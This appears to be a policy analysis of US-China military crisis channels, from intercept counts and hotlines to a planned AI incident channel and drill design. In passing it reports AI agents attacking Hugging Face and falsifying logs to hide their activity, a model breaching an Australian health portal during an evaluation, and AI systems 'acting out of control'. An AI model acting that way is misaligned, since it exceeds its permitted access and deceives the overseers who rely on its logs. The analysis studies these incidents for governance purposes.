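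Ely Ratner, then the assistant secretary of defence for the region, and Admiral John Aquilino, then the head of Indo-Pacific Command, presented the findings. Ratner described a "centralized and concerted campaign" to force American and allied militaries to change lawful operations. According to an account of the briefing by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, he also said the behaviour extended beyond the air. For example, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one on 3 June 2023. The count of 180 would not include that crossing because it covers intercepts of aircraft.

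The Pentagon's 2024 report lists examples of actions it considers coercive or risky, including flying acrobatics close to another aircraft, approaching at high speed, and releasing flares or chaff (material that confuses radar) in front of a plane. The report gives no minimum distance or speed, and its list ends with "other actions", so two observers could watch the same video and disagree about whether to count the encounter.

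The Pentagon also counts only what its own forces report, and outsiders can check very little of it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China's unsafe behaviour against the US* notes that the American release gave details of 15 incidents, fewer than one in twelve of those counted. The videos show specific manoeuvres, so they are good evidence that dangerous flying happened, but they cannot confirm the total or the comparison with the previous decade.

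China objects mainly to the American patrols themselves. After the November 2025 MMCA meeting, the Chinese navy criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, in which ships and aircraft pass through disputed areas to assert a right to be there. The navy said China "resolutely opposes any infringement and provocation", according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon quotes Chinese messaging that China is "justified to take forceful countermeasures" against activity it considers provocative.

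The United States and China disagree about what to count. If American patrols are lawful, the number of dangerous intercepts is a reasonable measure of the problem. China argues that the patrols are themselves the provocation and that intercepts are a response, in which case the number of patrols would be a better measure. More accurate data would not settle this disagreement, but the governments could still agree on narrower facts, such as how close two aircraft came, without agreeing on whether either should have been there.

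### What changed after contacts resumed

The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China had reduced risky intercepts of American aircraft "since late 2023", compared with the previous two years. A count is available for the earlier period, but the Pentagon did not say how much the number had fallen since.

In December 2024, a year after the improvement began, a senior defence official still listed unsafe operational behaviour and intimidation of allies among his most immediate concerns (Pentagon, *Senior Defense Official Briefs on 2024 China Military Power Report*, 2024).

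The decline in unsafe encounters began in late 2023, before the military policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the MMCA resumed in April 2024. Neither could have started the decline, though both may have helped to sustain it.

A decision by China's leaders is a more plausible cause. The Chinese military began accepting contact again only weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. If Ratner was right that commanders had directed the campaign, they could have ordered pilots to fly more safely before any officers met. The talks and the safer flying would then both result from a decision to improve relations. Reviewing cases with American officers would be more likely to help if individual pilots had been careless. The Pentagon's public evidence that commanders directed the campaign is indirect, since it relies partly on how Chinese officials justify the intercepts.

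Publicity may also have contributed to the decline. The Pentagon released its videos in October 2023, around the time the decline began or shortly before, and China may have wanted to avoid further embarrassment. Some of the decline could be chance, since it followed two exceptionally bad years.

To interpret the decline, analysts would also need to know how many American planes were flying near China. If the number of flights halved, the number of risky intercepts might also halve, even though each flight was as dangerous as before. Similarly, if the number of incidents stayed the same while the two militaries encountered each other more often, the average encounter could have become safer.

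Chinese military activity did increase over this period. The Pentagon reported that about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2024, up 63% from about 1,703 in 2023. Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft in this zone, which extends beyond its own airspace. Even these counts are uncertain, since the Pentagon had put the 2023 total at 1,641 a year earlier, using data from Taiwan's defence ministry. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) found that activity increased again in 2025 in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and near Japan. So China seems to have flown more safely around American aircraft while putting more military pressure on Taiwan.

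Encounters with American allies offer a rough comparison. If China had made all its pilots more cautious, allied crews should also have had fewer dangerous encounters. But in May 2024, a Chinese fighter fired flares in the path of an Australian helicopter over the Yellow Sea. The Washington Times (2025) reported that another released flares within 90 feet (27 metres) of an Australian patrol plane in February 2025. The Pentagon also reported that Chinese fighters fired flares at a Philippine fisheries plane and came as close as 15 metres.

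These cases suggest that China may have treated American aircraft differently, which would fit an effect of better relations with Washington. But they are individual incidents, with no rates from before and after. They also don't show whether the officers' talks or a decision by Xi caused any change. To test the effect of the talks, analysts would ideally compare periods when the MMCA met with periods when relations were equally good but it did not. The available record has no periods of the second kind.

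The Pentagon's incentives have also changed. In October 2023, officials wanted to draw attention to Chinese behaviour. The preface to the Pentagon's 2025 report described relations as stronger than they had been in many years. The Watch quoted the aim of the April 2025 MMCA session as reducing unsafe actions by the Chinese navy and air force, but by November 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was referring to unsafe "encounters", which does not assign blame. Neutral language may help officers work together, but a government that wants to show progress has less reason to publish bad numbers. A low count next year would be more convincing if officials also published their definitions and the footage behind it.

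### The 2014 rules as a model for military AI

In 2014, the US and Chinese militaries agreed on Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters. Each year, they use meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) to review how the rules are working. At the November 2025 meeting, officers went through typical encounters, evaluated how the two sides had carried out the rules and discussed improvements, according to CGTN (2025). They evaluated the rules again in May and November 2026.

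Officers can check a written promise against specific events. When a fighter approaches a patrol plane, both crews see it, and radar or video can show the distance between the planes. Months later, officers can compare records and ask whether the pilots followed the rules. An agreement on military AI would be easier to measure if it also applied to events that both sides could observe.

The public learns much less from the process than the officers do. The Chinese navy says the two sides evaluated the rules, but its published summaries do not include the number of encounters they examined or the number that broke the rules. According to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, the two sides agreed in May 2026 that effective communication helps frontline troops act more professionally. They did not publish evidence for this view. The militaries could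 protect sensitive details and still release the number of cases each side raised and the number both considered violations.

People also disagree about how much the rules have achieved. Kurt Campbell, a former American deputy secretary of state, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025 that China had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road", as The Watch reported. Taken literally, this overlooks the 2014 rules, but his complaint is understandable if they did little to restrain pilots. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts in a two-year period when the rules were already in place, so having a text was clearly not enough. The militaries' yearly review has at least given them a regular occasion to discuss that failure.

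For military AI, the closest equivalent would be a rule about uncrewed ships and aircraft. For example, the governments could agree to keep drones at least one kilometre from each other's crewed vessels. Sensors on both sides could record the distance, and the two militaries could review every breach through the MMCA. The rule would apply whether a person or a program was steering, so neither side would have to reveal its software.

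A count of unsafe encounters would not show why a drone came too close. Its operator may have ordered the approach, its navigation may have failed, or its software may have chosen a route that nobody expected, and all three can look identical to an outside observer. Activity logs could help distinguish them, but the drone's owner would have good reason not to share the logs because they might reveal how the drone detects and tracks targets.

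Past behaviour is also a weaker guide to software than to pilots. A reckless pilot endangers the aircraft nearby, but a software update can change how hundreds of drones behave overnight. A fleet might pass its yearly review in November and become dangerous in December without any visible change to the aircraft. Officers could ask each other to report major updates, but would have little way of knowing whether one went unreported.

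Small numbers would make progress hard to measure too. The Pentagon's count averages about 90 risky intercepts a year. If these happened independently, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about ten in either direction, so a fall to 60 would be noticeable. Serious military AI incidents may be much rarer. If they averaged two a year, about one year in seven would have none even if nothing had become safer, and a government could easily mistake such a year for success. Counting minor breaches as well would provide more data, but this would help only if those breaches had similar causes to the serious incidents.

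The MMCA's model of reviewing encounters fails almost completely for AI that advises commanders, because it is as hidden from foreign officers as the software in a nuclear command system. A program that recommends targets may give bad advice for months without producing anything another military can detect. The MMCA would have no encounter to review until a commander acted on that advice.

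## Crisis lines in use, and the planned AI incident channel

The MMCA's yearly reviews help officers learn from past encounters. During a crisis, governments may need to reach each other within hours or even minutes, and American officials have several times failed to reach Beijing.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres off Hainan island. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese base with 24 people aboard. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, spent the day trying to reach the foreign ministry and the military, but no senior official met him until the evening, about twelve hours after the collision. Prueher knew whom to call, because he was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and had met China's military leaders, but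 this didn't help him much. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after Prueher delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

The US and Chinese presidents had a direct line from 1998, but having the equipment did not guarantee a quick conversation. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin waited a week before speaking to President Bill Clinton by phone.

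The defence ministries agreed in February 2008 to set up their own line, the Defense Telephone Link. To use it, one ministry requests a call, and the other either agrees to a time or declines. In 2015 the two militaries added written procedures for using the link to notify each other of a crisis.

Those procedures made little difference in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said five days later that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

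Chinese officers have taken other calls. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called General Li Zuocheng in October 2020 and January 2021, and spoke to him both times. Milley called because intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack, and he later told Congress that he had wanted to reassure them. The difference may be that China was worried and wanted information in these cases, but in 1999, 2001 and 2023 it was angry about something the United States had done.

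Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and failed calls are probably overrepresented in the public record. American officials have a reason to complain publicly when Beijing refuses a call, but both governments usually keep quiet about calls that go well. Milley's calls became widely known only because two journalists described them in a book.

### The US-Soviet hotline in June 1967

The Washington-Moscow hotline opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, one of the most important Soviet messages had taken about half a day to arrive. The hotline carried text rather than speech, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a hurried mistranslation.

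Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin was the first leader to use the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis, on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The line had been open for almost four years, but Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, recalled that it ended in the Pentagon and that he had to get it connected to the White House.

Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over six days. The message most relevant to AI came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin they were going only to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could see the planes and might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. Kosygin replied within hours that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

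Johnson's message has the features that a warning about an AI agent would need. He gave an early description of something the Soviets could observe and might misread. Soviet forces could easily check his explanation by watching where the planes went, but an AI agent's purpose is much harder to observe.

The hotline also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. It is hard to tell how much the hotline contributed, because neither leader wanted a war and their diplomats were talking at the United Nations. But both leaders clearly found it useful, since they kept writing to each other even while making threats.

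### Why China may not answer

In 2023, China's defence ministry suggested that one reason for refusing a call was to avoid rewarding conduct it objected to. A quick conversation mainly suits the government that has just acted, because it helps everyone move on. Refusing a call is also an easy way to protest.

Chinese analysts also argue that crisis lines encourage risky behaviour. If American commanders expect a phone call to keep any accident from escalating, they may patrol closer to China's coast, and China would prefer that the patrols stop.

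Some of China's silence may just be delay. Command of China's troops rests with the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi, rather than with the defence minister, and junior officials have good reason to avoid foreigners until their leaders have agreed on a position. Leaders may also be waiting for facts. In 2001, their first reports of the collision came from the military, whose own pilot was involved.

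These explanations call for different remedies. If delay is the main problem, the two governments could authorise duty officers to acknowledge a message and ask factual questions without waiting for approval. If China refuses calls as a form of protest, better staffing will not help much. Experts doubt that the current military line would work well in a fast-moving crisis, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

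The usual reply is that a line can still help after the first day. In 2001 the two governments spent most of the crisis negotiating the wording of the American letter, and in 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. These cases show that later talks can be useful, but the talks went through diplomats, so they are weaker evidence that the governments need a dedicated line.

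Whether a late answer is good enough depends on how quickly the victim has to act. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a reply after twelve hours would probably be useless. But if an AI agent broke into a company's servers, investigators might need days or weeks to work out who was responsible, so a warning the next morning could still come before any decision to retaliate.

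China might also be more willing to take a call about an AI incident than it was to take Austin's call about the balloon. An American official could tell Beijing which computers an AI agent had reached and whether it was still running, which Chinese officials would want to know. But the caller would again represent the country that Beijing held responsible, and if Chinese officials accepted that the event was an accident, they would find it harder to protest about it later.

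### From an AI company to a foreign capital

After the EP-3 collision and the balloon shootdown, both governments knew roughly what had happened. In an AI incident, the company that built the system may be the only one able to know, and it may not have noticed the incident. A warning sent over the AI incident channel, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026, would have to pass through several steps before it could help.

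The two governments' matching texts establish only that there will be a channel for AI incidents. Bessent has since said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Step | What officials have said publicly | What remains open |
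|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | Nothing specific to the channel | Who monitors agents, and how closely |
| The company reports to its government | Nothing specific to the channel | Which incidents, and how soon |
| The government decides whether to notify | Bessent: the incident should be serious | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| A named sender contacts a named receiver | Bessent: each government reports on its own models | Which offices are at each end |
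| The receiver checks the message | Nothing | What evidence accompanies a warning |
| The receiver replies | Nothing | The deadline and content of a reply |
| Both sides protect sensitive details | Nothing | Who may see or reuse the information |

One explanation for the gaps is lack of time. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that, according to people connected with the Chinese negotiators, the September schedule had been very tight and the two governments planned to take up specifics in November.

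The hardest choice is probably what should trigger a notification. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes another possibility from the talks before the summit, which was to report any action by an autonomous system that the other country could mistake for an attack.

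Triolo's trigger could produce too many alerts. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology site, says that the British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If only one in a hundred involved an American system in China or a Chinese system in the United States, there would be about three alerts a month. Staff could handle three, but they might stop paying attention if there were about thirty.

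Chan's standard would keep the number down, but it would miss some of the cases that are easiest to mistake for a hostile act. Spies usually try not to damage the systems they enter. A Chinese ministry that found an American agent reading its files would see no physical or economic harm, but would have good reason to suspect espionage.

Requiring notice of any incident that the other government might misread fits the channel's purpose best. Officials would have to guess how a rival would interpret an event, and they may guess wrong. Shared examples would make this easier than an abstract definition. For instance, the two governments could agree that any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a military, health or energy network requires notice, even if the agent did no damage.

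The two governments would also have to agree on who decides how serious an incident is. 虎嗅网 reports a dispute over who determines that an event is a serious threat to national security, and says China opposes letting one government set the threshold alone. 玉渊谭天 argues the two countries should first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. A full classification could take years to negotiate, so the channel could start with two grades, one for incidents that require a message and one for incidents that require a call to the leaders.

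Sisson's comments to VOA suggest where to draw the line between those grades. She said communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not use the channel to report an attack it ordered, but it might pass on a warning about criminals. Tom's Hardware says the September proposal covered warnings about rogue AI actors anywhere in the world.

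Some AI errors may fall outside the channel. 虎嗅网 recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the assessment and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the case. If the account is right, no company had an incident to report and no agent entered a Chinese system, but the error could have led to an armed confrontation.

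The evidence that this near miss led to the channel is weak. The commentary suggests a link because CNN published its story two days before the September talks in New York. But neither government has connected the near miss to the channel, and Trump and Xi had already discussed AI risks in May.

### Who answers, and how they check a warning

The technical staff Triolo has in mind could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Bessent leads for the United States, but 虎嗅网 says China has not clearly named anyone to take charge of the line. The Straits Times reports that Jiang, the Fudan scholar, has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

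A separate military line makes sense if the AI channel's messages go to a finance ministry. But it would be a fourth channel, alongside the AI channel, the presidents' line and the Defense Telephone Link. An official dealing with a runaway AI agent would need to know which one to use, and two offices could easily send different accounts of the same event. The governments could reduce this risk by choosing one office to receive every AI warning and pass it on.

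The receiver then has to decide whether to believe the warning, and a denial of hostile intent would not be enough on its own. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

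Some facts that a warning could include are easier to check, such as when the agent was active, which addresses it connected from and which systems it reached. Chinese technicians could compare these details with their own server records without seeing any part of the model. A match would show that the sender knew what had happened, but not that it was an accident, since the organiser of a deliberate attack would have the same details.

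A complete list is still a fairly credible sign of an accident. An intelligence service that had placed an agent in a Chinese network would lose its access by revealing every system the agent had reached, while a government dealing with a real accident would lose much less. The receiver would need to search for systems missing from the list, because the sender could leave some out to protect the rest of an operation. The company's records may also be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified logs to hide their activity, so an honest government could unknowingly pass on a false account.

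Warnings should therefore be open to correction. According to BOL News, Jiang's proposed hotline would let officials say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Being able to say that it was still under investigation could be especially useful in the first hour, when a confident claim would often be premature. If officials could speak only once they were certain, they would tend to stay silent while the other government drew its own conclusions.

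LaRoche argues that the two governments lack a common understanding of how to respond when one notifies the other of an incident. A minimal reply would confirm that the message had reached someone with authority and name a contact for further questions. The receiver might also promise not to retaliate for a set period while both sides investigate, but a government that still suspected an attack would be reluctant to promise this.

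玉渊谭天 calls for rules on how quickly each side must report, what it must share and what happens if it fails to report. Penalties seem unrealistic between rivals, and they could discourage late reports, which are still better than none. It would be more practical to let each government ask why it was not warned and expect a written answer.

Secrecy limits all of this, as Triolo warned. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details. The times and addresses of an intrusion would meet that standard better than a model's training methods or internal safeguards. But a rival can learn even from a short warning that a company lost control of its system and roughly how long the company took to notice. American officials may hesitate to share that with a competitor.

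### How a warning about the Australian breach would have fared

The breach of the Australian health portal gives some idea of how long the first steps take. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said its model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

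The breach happened in June, and the Australian government heard of it in September, 9 to 17 weeks later. OpenAI discovered what its model had done in August, at least a month after the breach. The government heard between one day and two months after that discovery.

If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, faster detection would have helped far more than a faster line to Beijing. The American government could not have sent a warning before August, even over a perfect line. If American officials had then needed a day to assess the case and China had ignored the message for another twelve hours, as in 2001, this would have added only a day and a half to a delay of many weeks.

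The company's report to its own government could have caused the next delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law mainly covers cases involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Australian breach probably would not have qualified. If it had, the report would have gone to a California state office, not to the federal officials who would use the channel.

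The threshold might have prevented any warning. Unauthorised access to the portal would meet Triolo's trigger, but American officials applying Chan's standard could reasonably have concluded that nobody had suffered serious harm. Beijing might then have discovered the agent on its own and wondered why Washington had said nothing.

The victim of an AI incident may well discover it before the AI's developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its platform on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not determine until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report major network incidents within an hour, so the Chinese government might learn of an intrusion from a hospital long before the US government learned of it from the developer.

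The two governments should therefore also use the channel to ask each other questions. For example, Chinese officials could send the time of an intrusion and the addresses involved, and ask whether an American company's system was responsible. Each government would need the authority to make its country's companies search their records quickly. Neither government has said publicly that the channel will work this way.

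### What a drill could measure

Serious crises are too rare to show how reliable a line is. The unanswered calls described above came years apart, in crises that differed in several ways. A drill can test the same steps many times under known conditions. Operators tested the US-Soviet hotline every hour, the Americans transmitting on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. They often sent passages from literature, which tested the equipment and the translators without any risk that someone would mistake a test for a real warning.

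The simplest measure for the AI channel is whether anyone answers. Suppose each government makes one unannounced test call a month. A line that failed one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing the first twelve tests, so one year without a failure would be encouraging but not conclusive. After 60 tests without a failure, even a one-in-twenty failure rate would be unlikely.

Drills can also measure response times. The two governments should record how long the receiver takes to acknowledge a message and to answer a factual question, because a duty officer can acknowledge a message alone but may need permission to answer a question. The slowest replies matter more than the average. Drills should include nights, weekends and public holidays, since the EP-3 collision happened on a Sunday and the balloon shootdown on a Saturday.

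The most informative drill would test whether both governments classify the same incidents alike. Each could receive the same 20 invented incidents and decide separately which ones required a warning. Suppose each chose four, but only two of their choices matched. They would agree on 16 of the 20 cases, or 80%, yet half of the incidents that one government considered serious would bring no warning from the other.

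Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance. In this example, two governments that each picked four cases at random would agree 68% of the time, mostly about incidents that neither reported. The observed agreement is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two governments could then discuss the disputed cases, revise their examples and repeat the exercise with new ones. A rise in kappa from one year to the next would be direct evidence that the dialogue had improved their shared understanding.

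A drill is a poor test of whether China would answer during a real crisis. Chinese officials had working phones in 2001 and 2023, and seem to have chosen to stay silent. An official who answers a routine test every month might still refuse a call after an American agent had damaged a Chinese power grid. Regular tests might make refusal less likely by making it a routine duty to answer, so that answering concedes nothing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for the two countries to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Tests that continued in the week after new chip controls or a military incident would be better evidence of willingness to answer than tests in a calm month.

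Each government can test its own half of the channel without the other's cooperation. American officials could ask a company to run a harmless simulated escape without telling its monitoring team, then record how long the team took to notice and how long the report took to reach the office that would contact Beijing. China could do the same with its own companies. The Australian case suggests that these domestic drills would reveal the longest delays. The drills could begin before the two governments agree on a threshold or name the people at each end.

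## Suspended and cancelled contacts

China cancelled most of its regular talks with the US military in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, it refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon. The new AI dialogue could stop just as abruptly as the military talks did, so it helps to know how similar contacts have fared in past disputes.

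### Who broke off contact, and for how long

The US and China have each suspended military contacts with the other. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a report for the US Congress, describes how Washington suspended contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and resumed them in late 1993. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, the White House objected to a Pentagon memo that outlined a full suspension, so Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved contacts case by case. China suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010.

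China's response to Pelosi's visit was the broadest. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three military contacts that China cancelled: the theatre commanders' talks, the defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. China also suspended work in five other areas: the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, narcotics and climate change (CGTN, 2022).

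In the table, the months run from the announcement or first refusal to the first resumed meeting or activity.

| Began | Contact | Stopped by | Stated reason | Months until it resumed | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | Military contacts | US | Tiananmen crackdown | About 52 | Clinton's decision to re-engage China |
| April 2001 | Senior defence talks | US | EP-3 collision | About 20 | Jiang Zemin's visit to Texas |
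| October 2008 | Military exchanges | China | Arms sale to Taiwan | 5 | President Barack Obama's inauguration |
| January 2010 | Military exchanges | China | Arms sale to Taiwan | 8 | Preparations for President Hu Jintao's state visit |
| August 2022 | Climate talks | China | Pelosi's visit | 3 | Biden-Xi summit in Bali |
| August 2022 | Defence policy talks | China | Pelosi's visit | 17 | Woodside summit |
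| August 2022 | Counternarcotics cooperation | China | Pelosi's visit | 18 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | MMCA meetings | China | Pelosi's visit | 20 | Woodside summit |
| August 2022 | Return of illegal immigrants | China | Pelosi's visit | About 23 | Ministers' talks in Vienna |
| August 2022 | Theatre commanders' talks | China | Pelosi's visit | 25 | Woodside summit; Sullivan's visit to Beijing |
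| August 2022 | Legal assistance; transnational crime | China | Pelosi's visit | No clear date | Unclear |
| February 2023 | Blinken's visit to Beijing | US | Chinese balloon | 4 | Sullivan's talks with China's top diplomat |
| February 2023 | Defence ministers' calls and meetings | China | Balloon shootdown, then US sanctions on China's minister | 14 | Woodside summit; a new Chinese minister |
| July 2024 | Nuclear arms-control talks | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | No clear date | Unclear |
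| November 2024 | Defence ministers' meeting | China | Arms sales to Taiwan | 10 | Trump's return to office |

China cut some military contacts in 2022, but the two countries' defence ministers, Austin and Wei, still met in Cambodia that November. China began refusing contact at that level after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and in June 2023 it turned down a meeting in Singapore between Austin and its new minister, Li Shangfu. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first. Washington never lifted them, but China replaced Li that autumn, and his successor, Dong Jun, spoke to Austin the following April.

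The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales* describes the November 2023 round of nuclear talks as the first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said in July 2024 that China would hold off on discussing another round. It is unclear whether officials held a comparable round before November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks.

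Most of the restarts followed a summit or a change of president, and five followed the Woodside summit. So a long interruption mainly shows that relations between the two countries' leaders were bad, and is weak evidence about the quality of the talks.

### Why talks are easy to withdraw

A government has few ways to protest without much risk or harm to itself. Tariffs hurt its own importers, and military exercises risk an accident. Cancelling a meeting does almost no immediate harm, makes news in both countries and is easy to reverse. If the meeting would have reduced the risk of a collision, cancelling it leaves that risk slightly higher, but a collision is still unlikely that year.

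Talks also give leverage to whichever government values them less. Suppose a year of meetings is worth ten points to Washington and four to Beijing. By cancelling, Beijing gives up four points to impose a loss of ten, and it can hope for a concession in exchange for returning. If both valued the meetings at ten, a threat to cancel would be less attractive and less believable. Kan reports that some critics in Washington thought American officials valued military contacts so highly that they had given the Chinese military leverage.

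The United States can also gain leverage by withholding contact. For years after the EP-3 collision, China's military wanted Rumsfeld to visit because it would mark a full return to normal military relations. He went in October 2005.

It is hard to find a case where a suspension achieved the suspending government's stated aim. The United States sold arms to Taiwan again in 2010, after China's 2008 suspension, and in 2011, after China's 2010 suspension. American officials may have delayed or trimmed some sales to protect the talks, which outsiders would not see. China may also have been content with a visible protest, in which case the suspensions succeeded once they were reported.

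The stated reason may also be incomplete. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argued that disappointing results from earlier official and unofficial discussions may have contributed to China's July 2024 decision to suspend the talks. If so, the arms sales gave China a convenient occasion to leave talks it already found unrewarding. The table therefore records only the reasons that governments chose to give.

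### Whether safety talks should be exempt

American officials have long argued that the two militaries should keep talking about safety whatever else they disagree about. In Singapore in June 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that China was withholding military contacts over arms sales, and said interruptions would not change American policy on Taiwan. When China halted the nuclear talks in 2024, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the decision "unfortunate", according to The Spokesman-Review.

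Accidents are most dangerous when relations are bad, so a safety channel that closes when relations worsen is unavailable when it would be most useful. Both countries would suffer from an accidental war, so neither does the other a favour by helping to prevent one.

Chinese officials reply that talks depend on political conditions, and that Washington had damaged those conditions. In 2024 the foreign ministry said repeated US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for arms-control talks (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). The ministry said it remained willing to communicate on the basis of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation" (Asia News Network, *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US*, 2024). In 2022 it had rejected a US charge that China had overreacted, and called its cancellations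 justified (Wang, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*, 2022).

Beijing sees arms sales to Taiwan as a security danger in themselves, so it sees little sense in discussing military risk with the country adding to it while treating the sales as a separate matter. Exempting risk talks from suspension, like answering a crisis call quickly, would also mostly benefit the government that had just acted. The United States has not consistently followed its own rule that contacts should continue during disputes. It restricted military contacts in 2001 and postponed Blinken's visit in 2023.

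The American argument still seems stronger for narrow channels. A dispute about arms sales is a reason to call off a discussion of nuclear doctrine, but a poor reason for two captains to stop discussing how to avoid a collision. China may have come to accept some of this distinction. In 2024 it halted the nuclear talks in July but let its theatre commander speak to Paparo in September. That November it refused a meeting between the defence ministers in Laos, yet the MMCA met the same month. Two episodes in one year don't establish a policy, and China may have kept the contacts that were useful to it. But they are a reason to keep an AI incident channel administratively separate from the broader AI dialogue, so that a government can suspend the dialogue without closing the channel.

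### How the AI dialogue lapsed

Nobody announced a suspension of the AI dialogue after Geneva, but China could have turned down another round without the public knowing. According to Wang (2024), in *Arms control consultations with US halted*, China confirmed its halt to the nuclear talks only after the press had quoted American officials as saying that it had declined a second round of those talks. But the Chinese foreign ministry was still listing a second AI round among its plans in August 2024, a month after it had stopped the nuclear talks, so a deliberate freeze on AI seems unlikely, at least at that stage.

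The American election could explain part of the delay. Biden left the race in July 2024, and Chinese officials had little reason to build a dialogue with an administration that would leave office in January. But the two governments still worked together on other issues in those months, including the military talks and the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, which Xi agreed to after Trump had won. The election might have made a second round a lower priority without preventing it.

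The change of administration explains more of what happened in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the officials who had led the Geneva delegation left. Meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) continued through the same transition, supported by a signed agreement, a yearly schedule and permanent staff in both militaries. The new officials inherited nothing similar from the Geneva talks.

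Export controls are a less convincing explanation, because they were still in force when the two governments restarted AI talks in September 2026. If China had been refusing to talk until the controls were eased, it dropped that condition with no public sign of a concession in return. China did complain about the controls in Geneva, and Washington tightened them again in December 2024, so they must have made Chinese officials less keen to talk.

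The remaining explanation is a lack of interest, and the restart offers some support for it. Trump had been president for 20 months by then, so neither a new administration nor softer chip rules brought the talks back. The more recent changes were the summer's run of incidents with AI agents and perhaps a rise in American confidence. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve AI discussions. By the same logic, the administration would have been warier in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that made the lead look narrow.

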